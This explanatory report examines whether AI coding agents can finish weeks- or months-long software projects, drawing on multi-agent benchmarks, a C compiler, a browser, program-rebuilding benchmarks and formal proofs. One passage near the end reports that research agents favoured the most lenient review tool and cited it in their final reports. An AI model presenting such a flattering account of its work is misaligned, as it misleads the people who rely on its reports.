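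Suppose each answer is correct with probability *p* and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative. The chance of completing *s* steps with a winning margin of *k* votes is:

*success probability = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)*

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, taking a single answer per step gives practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a three-vote lead raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle needs only slightly more answers per step.

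MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake. A preliminary test ran 10,000 random steps twice, and no step went wrong both times, which suggested that the errors were close to independent. They weren't entirely independent, since a few steps were unusually hard and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle is an easy case for splitting. Each position has one correct next move under the given strategy, so the system can count identical answers as votes, but two good programmers writing the same function will rarely produce identical code. The puzzle's entire state can also be described in a few words, and no later move reveals that an earlier one was a bad idea.

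Most importantly, Meyerson and colleagues gave the agents a strategy for splitting up the problem, because they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could invent one. They also tried having agents propose ways to split a problem and vote on them. This gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but the researchers leave open how many important problems can be split this finely.

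### What resists splitting

Fred Brooks, who managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people have to learn the project, usually from colleagues who would otherwise be working on it. The number of pairs who might need to talk also grows as *n*(*n* − 1)/2, from 28 in a team of eight to 496 in a team of 32.

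An article in Communications of the ACM (2019) counters that Brooks's law mostly describes bad management. With enough money, suitable people and good managers, a project can finish sooner, though only down to a minimum schedule. That limit matters less to this forecast, which concerns whether agents can complete a project at all. Agents working one after another would avoid the growing number of conversations that comes with adding people, but each would still need to learn what the last one knew.

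Agents read quickly, and Cotra points out that they are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. But a record helps only if its writer foresaw what the next worker would need. An engineer who has spent two weeks on a project remembers which approaches failed and why, and may not realise that any of this is worth writing down.

Someone also has to choose the pieces and define the interfaces between them. In the online shop, the plan must specify how the checkout and the stock list handle two customers trying to buy the last item. Otherwise, two agents can write parts that each work alone but together sell that item twice. A planner who foresaw every such problem would already have done much of the hard thinking.

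Some subtasks emerge only once the work is under way. When each fix reveals another problem, as in METR's debugging example, nobody can list every subtask on the first day. Engineers may also have to redo pieces that passed every check in the first week if they learn in the third that the database is too slow.

Other work belongs to the project as a whole. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, an essay based on experience at METR, notes that month-long tasks often involve talking to the people who want the software and writing code that others can maintain. Long tasks also require decisions about how to spend the remaining time and computing power, and models often stick with a failing approach. Checking each piece separately won't reveal that the team is building the wrong product.

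How easily a project can be developed in small increments also depends on the kind of software. Redwood Research considers incremental development much harder for distributed systems, in which many computers work together, and for software built around complex algorithms. Many other programs are mostly large collections of separate features, which suit incremental development.

One way to compare how well projects split is to imagine an unlimited supply of skilled newcomers, each of whom works for a fixed time and then leaves. The shorter the stints can be while still finishing the project at a reasonable cost, the better it splits. If the project is to copy an existing program that has a full set of tests, a newcomer can pick a failing test, see how the original behaves and write the missing code, so stints of a few days might be enough. A new product with an unsettled design would need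 people who stayed much longer.

### Experiments with teams of coding agents

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested many of these difficulties directly in *CooperBench*, which gave pairs of agents two features to add to the same open-source project. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. Agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed both features only 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent doing both. Letting the agents message each other reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, didn't do what they had promised, and misjudged what their partners were doing.

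Newer models have the same problem. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs of requests. Some pairs required incompatible changes to the same code unless the agents found a joint design, and the others required the two pieces to share an interface.

| Set-up | Same code | Shared interface |
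|---|---|---|
| One agent does both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent delegates to two sub-agents | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents work in turn | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents work in parallel and exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents work in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| One agent does both and can run the scoring tests | 98% | 100% |
| Two agents work in parallel, each with its own tests | 38% | – |

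The last two rows show both the value and the limits of a good checker. With access to the tests, a single agent completed nearly everything, at a lower cost than without them. Agents working in parallel gained much less, because tests of each half can't show whether the halves work together. Across the parallel set-ups, in 58% of failures on the same-code pairs, each half passed its own tests but the two couldn't be combined. When the pieces shared an interface, the usual fault was a mismatch in a name, the form of a function or the shape of the data.

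Working in turn recovered most of the loss, so a project's owner can avoid much of the difficulty by giving up speed. The order still matters, since success on the same-code pairs averaged 60% in one order and 46% in the other across six combinations of open-weight models and agent software.

Records of earlier work didn't always help. When the second agent could see the history of the first agent's edits, it overwrote them in 30% of hand-offs, up from 15% without the history. The second agent often mistook these edits for failed attempts at its own task. A note explaining the purpose of each edit might prevent this.

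These two benchmarks probably overstate the loss from splitting a well-planned project. Their designers looked for requests that conflict with each other, whereas a competent planner would try to keep such work together. The delegation row is closer to how a planner would run a project, and it shows a loss of four to nine percentage points, though the loss was about 13 points for the open-weight models.

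Tests on more ordinary work also show little benefit from adding agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on the same total computing budget. On SWE-bench Verified, the teams' success rates were 2–15% lower in relative terms, though each set-up attempted only 20 issues. Teams did 57–81% better on financial analysis, where agents can research different questions at once, but 39–70% worse on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last.

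A manager agent can reduce the spread of errors by checking the workers' results, but only if it can recognise bad ones. *BOAD* (2025) found that a manager with specialised sub-agents was better than a single agent at fixing bugs that needed changes in several places. But the team sometimes failed where the single agent succeeded, because the manager accepted a sub-agent's wrong analysis as fact. In those cases the manager is the imperfect checker from the arithmetic, and everything built on the mistake it accepted is wrong too.

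Planning seems to help more as tasks get harder. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a pair in which one agent plans and the other acts. The single agent was competitive and cheaper overall, but on one business system, 13 of the 24 tasks on which the pair did better were hard ones with several dependent steps. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) found that single agents did better across its tests as a whole, but teams of agents built more complete programs. For code review, *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) found that one agent matched and sometimes beat a team of specialist agents.

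Large teams have received less study. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between one and 32 agents build small web applications, such as a library management system. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but total use rose with every increase in team size. Token use per agent also doesn't measure the quality of the result, so this finding doesn't show that eight is the best team size. They also tried a structure based on Brooks's "surgical team", in which specialists work mainly through a coordinator. It produced work of competitive quality for a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

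None of these experiments involved a month-long project. Most used tasks that one agent could attempt alone, which puts splitting at a disadvantage. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a month of work may not fit. Redwood Research thinks the program that organises an agent's work becomes important once a task would fill at least a third of that window. If a large project isn't divided, the agent may lose track of the work.

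### Which projects the argument covers

The argument is strongest for projects that have a fixed goal and results that a program can test at every stage, including after the pieces are combined. Reimplementing an existing program, translating code into another language and making the same change across thousands of files often meet these conditions. Developers have already made most of the design decisions, and agents can check each new piece against the existing program's behaviour.

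For this kind of work, the mid-2027 date is probably too late. In April 2026, Redwood Research estimated that 50% horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 20-fold difference brings the date forward by almost 16 months, to March 2026. The estimate is one researcher's judgement from a small number of trials, and it applies only at 50% success. Some of the difference may come from these projects being easy to split, and that part wouldn't carry over to work that one worker has to keep track of as a whole.

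An online shop falls somewhere in between. Agents could build many of its pages separately, but one worker would have to work out how orders, payments and stock fit together, and that piece might take a week or more. A forecaster should compare the horizon with the time that piece would take, then allow for errors that tests of the finished shop would miss.

Splitting a project into shorter tasks helps little when the users of a new product don't yet know what they want, or when each fix for a bug makes it reappear somewhere else. In such cases, the longest task takes up most of the project, so the forecast still depends on agents reaching a time horizon of about a month on that kind of work.

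## What happened when agents were given projects of weeks or months?

In the first half of 2026, agents built a C compiler, a rough web browser and a near-perfect copy of a 16,000-line scientific program. Each would have taken people weeks or months, and METR's trend doesn't reach tasks of that length until 2027 or later. But the agents that succeeded nearly always had an existing program or specification to follow and a fast automatic way to check their work. The few published attempts without these went much worse.

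### A C compiler in two weeks

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the C language in February 2026. The goal was to compile Linux, a demanding test because the operating system's core is so large. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. They had no manager, so each agent claimed a job by writing a small text file, did the work on its own copy of the code, merged the result and started again.

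Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, doesn't estimate how long a person would need, but he says the $20,000 cost was a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself. At the $120 an hour that Ord assumed for a software engineer, $20,000 buys one work-month, so Carlini's comparison implies well over a month of work.

Carlini left the programming to the agents and spent most of his effort on the tests. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he set up stricter checks on every change. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If Linux failed to run, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, so the agents could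 look for different bugs in different files. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) has a fair title, because the agents might have stayed stuck without this test.

The finished compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor and several large databases, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It also has serious defects. On ordinary PC processors, it relies on GCC to compile the code for one stage of starting Linux, because its own output is too big. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations off. It fails to build some projects, and Carlini considers the compiler's own code reasonable but nowhere near as good as an expert's. He tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new changes often broke things that had worked.

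Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). He concluded that AI is automating implementation, which makes design and long-term care of the code more important, and that rewriting and translating existing software is becoming work for AI.

### A browser that "kind of works"

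The month before, the coding company Cursor had given agents a bigger project with a less exact goal. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes hundreds of agents working at once on a web browser, the kind of project that he says typically takes a human team months. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as building the C compiler took.

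Cursor first tried a single agent, but the task overwhelmed it, according to *Towards self-driving codebases*, Plushcap's summary of the company's follow-up post. Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Willison (2026) explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the agents ran for a week without human intervention. Cursor's chief executive said the result "kind of works".

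An outside trial supports that description. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reproduces Willison's notes on using the browser. Google's homepage looked mostly correct, but the name on the tab was garbled, the buttons had lost their styling, and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. A person sees such faults at a glance, but agents may miss them because they are much weaker at judging what is on a screen than at running tests. Willison was judging what the browser displayed, not the quality of its code.

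Willison had recently predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and now thought he might have been off by three years. He had said the "cheat code" for such a project was the web's conformance suites, which are public tests of whether a browser follows the standards. The browser is still only a partial success. Users of the compiler can run Linux with it, but few people would choose this browser, because it garbles the name of a tab.

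### Rebuilding existing programs

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, gives better evidence of how often agents succeed than the two impressive builds. Agents have to rebuild 25 existing programs, including programming-language interpreters and tools for cryptography and biology. They can run the original program and have its documentation and some example tests, but they can't read its source code or use the internet. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, so an agent can't pass by storing the right answers.

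The best-known result concerns gotree, a toolkit for biologists that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The range is wide because nobody has timed an engineer on the task. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which is a failure under the benchmark's rule, although Epoch AI reasonably treats it as near-perfect.

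When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' estimate that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Every model failed the most complex tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the hardest programs at weeks to months of human work. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days without help and cost $2,600.

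Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows each attempt seven days and ten billion tokens. The benchmark is still not fully solved. *Contamination* may affect the scores, since the programs are open source and a model may have seen their code in training. But agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they seemed to remember, so memory probably isn't the main explanation for the scores.

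Agents can score far lower on similar tasks. In *ProgramBench*, they receive only a finished program and its documentation. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, fully rebuilt one of 200 programs (0.5%) and passed at least 95% of the tests on about another 13.5%. MirrorCode also gives agents example tests, a tool that scores their work as they go, and a very large budget. The two benchmarks use different programs, so this extra help can't explain the whole difference in scores.

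Both benchmarks are strict, requiring a program to pass every test. If a rebuilt program had a one in 1,000 chance of failing each test, independently, it would pass all 2,001 of gotree's tests only 14% of the time. Such a program might be good enough for a company to use, or the company might need the one command that was broken.

Hobbyists do related work on commercial video games, reconstructing a game's source code from the finished program. This used to take teams of volunteers years, and hobbyists now use AI for it. The work suits agents because a computer can check the rebuilt code against the original game. The years of volunteer effort are a poor measure of task length, because many people shared the work in their spare time.

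### Security proofs for 123 libraries

*Formal verification* proves that a program meets a specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. A separate program checks each step of the proof. Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had written them for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

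The specifications came from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project checks libraries for crashes by feeding them huge numbers of semi-random inputs, a method called *fuzzing*. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input under 64 MB could cause a crash. While doing so, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let data overflow the memory set aside for it.

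EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs, which cover 239 test programs that each call certain parts of a library. They guarantee that the compiled program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They don't guarantee that the library produces correct results, so a library for reading images could return a blank picture every time and still satisfy such a proof.

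Anthropic's example of how much work verification used to take is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took 20 person-years. The comparison is loose because the seL4 team proved something much stronger, that the kernel does what its specification requires. People had to write that specification and work out many of the methods along the way. Multiplying 20 person-years by 123 libraries would therefore be meaningless. The libraries are also separate jobs, so the project is a large collection of tasks rather than one very long task. Without an estimate of how long an expert would need for a typical library, nobody can place the project on the time-horizon scale. The human contribution wasn't trivial, since Anthropic's report has 15 authors.

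A Google project is closer to seL4 in ambition. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. Agents wrote the 6.5 million lines of proof on their own, but people guided the writing of the specification. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that have to be taken on trust.

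The proof checker cannot detect errors in that trusted part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. In *Who watches the watchers*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory bug in the software underneath it, which the proof had not covered.

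Agents have also formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task that resembles programming because a program has to check the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of agents finished in just under two weeks, closely following Andrew Wiles's original proof. Mathematicians had expected the work to take several years, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic's first attempt failed, and the second worked after the company gave Claude a tool for planning the next step. The result is correct but does not yet meet the standards of the main community library of such proofs, just as code can pass its tests but fail a maintainer's review.

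### What the successes have in common

In every clear success, somebody had already settled what the result should be. Carlini's agents had GCC and years of accumulated compiler tests, the agents in MirrorCode had a working program to imitate, and the agents formalising Fermat's Last Theorem had Wiles's proof. They could also check their work easily at any moment, so a bad decision wasted some time but rarely ruined the project.

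The same is probably true of large changes to existing code. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* relays Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 took one day to make a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase at the payments company Stripe, and that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. This estimate comes from the model's seller and an early customer, so it deserves less weight than MirrorCode's.

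The lack of a specification can hold up part of a project, as it did with Solidus, a compiler for Solidity, which is a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. According to Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, no human read or wrote any of the code, though people were still heavily involved. Only the second half of the compiler exists, partly because Solidity had no formal definition against which anyone could prove the first half correct. Paradigm has since built a definition, which it expects to contain gaps, and is inviting people to find them.

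### Did these projects arrive ahead of the trend?

The table applies the formula for projected dates to the human effort each project would have taken. The formula starts from a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles it every 3.6 months. For the browser, the table counts "months for a team" as at least two people working for two months.

| Project | Date | Human effort, and who estimated it | When METR's trend reaches that length |
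|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | January 2026 | Months for a team (Cursor) | February 2028 or later |
| C compiler | February 2026 | Over a month (implied by Carlini's costs) | After July 2027 |
| Redwood Research's two projects | By April 2026 | 3–12 months (the researcher who ran them) | December 2027 to July 2028 |
| gotree | June 2026 | 2–17 weeks (Epoch AI and METR) | March 2027 to February 2028 |

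The third row comes from trials in which a researcher at Redwood Research gave the agents an ordinary amount of personal attention, consisting of one to two hours of written guidance and occasional reminders. One product matched or beat a closed-source program in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The other looked likely to end up worse than the best open-source equivalent. Both had low-quality code. The agents had therefore done months of useful work without finishing a product that a customer would accept.

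All four projects came between nine months and more than two years earlier than the trend predicted. That doesn't by itself refute the trend, because an agent can complete some tasks much longer than its 50% horizon. With Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and the slope from the earlier worked example, an agent would complete about 8% of month-long tasks. Carlini was also looking for a project at the edge of what the model could do, and had already tried the same one on earlier models. If people choose projects this way and publish the ones that work, they will produce a list of early successes whatever the true horizon is.

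MirrorCode is better evidence because it uses a fixed set of programs and reports failures as well as successes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on programs ranging from small utilities to ones that would take a person months. Its 50% horizon on this kind of work must lie somewhere in that range, but finding it would require knowing how long each program would take a person.

Gotree alone would take a person an estimated 80 to 680 hours, about four to 45 times the horizon of 15 to 19 hours that Anthropic's capability scores implied for Claude Opus 4.7. Redwood Research's estimate of a 20-fold gap for easily checked software is within that range. However, gotree has more than 40 commands. If the work divides evenly among them, each takes a person two to 17 hours, which is within the model's horizon. The success on gotree may therefore be compatible with METR's measurement if the agent could work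 on one command at a time and test it before moving on. Epoch AI points out that the agent still has to devise a structure for the whole program, so the work can't have split entirely into separate commands.

### Projects with no answer to copy

The most careful test of agents on open-ended work concerns research, not commercial software. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The papers' authors rejected both results outright. A second model with different agent software failed in the same ways.

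The agents did have a kind of check on their work, since they reviewed their own drafts. R&D World reports that these reviews found many of the faults that human experts later raised, and never recommended accepting the work. The agents mostly failed to fix the faults and kept following unpromising ideas. When review tools disagreed, they gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. A failing software test usually points to something an agent can repair, while a criticism such as "This idea is not interesting enough" is much less help in deciding what to change.

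Redwood Research's trials showed a similar contrast. The same set-up that did months of useful work on software made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on an AI research task. The starting point was already well optimised and further gains needed good ideas, but the agents spent most of their time on small adjustments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a new Epoch AI evaluation.

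There is little evidence about month-long software projects that lack a reference or a good checker. The clearest failures come from research, which needs more new ideas than most software does, so they are weak evidence about, say, a stock-control system for a company whose staff disagree about what it should do. None of the projects above had agents working alone take such a system from a vague first request to a product in daily use. Companies also have more reason to publicise a browser that half works than an abandoned internal system. For this kind of project, the maintainers' reviews and OpenAI's records of delegated tasks are still the better guide, even though those tasks took hours rather than months.
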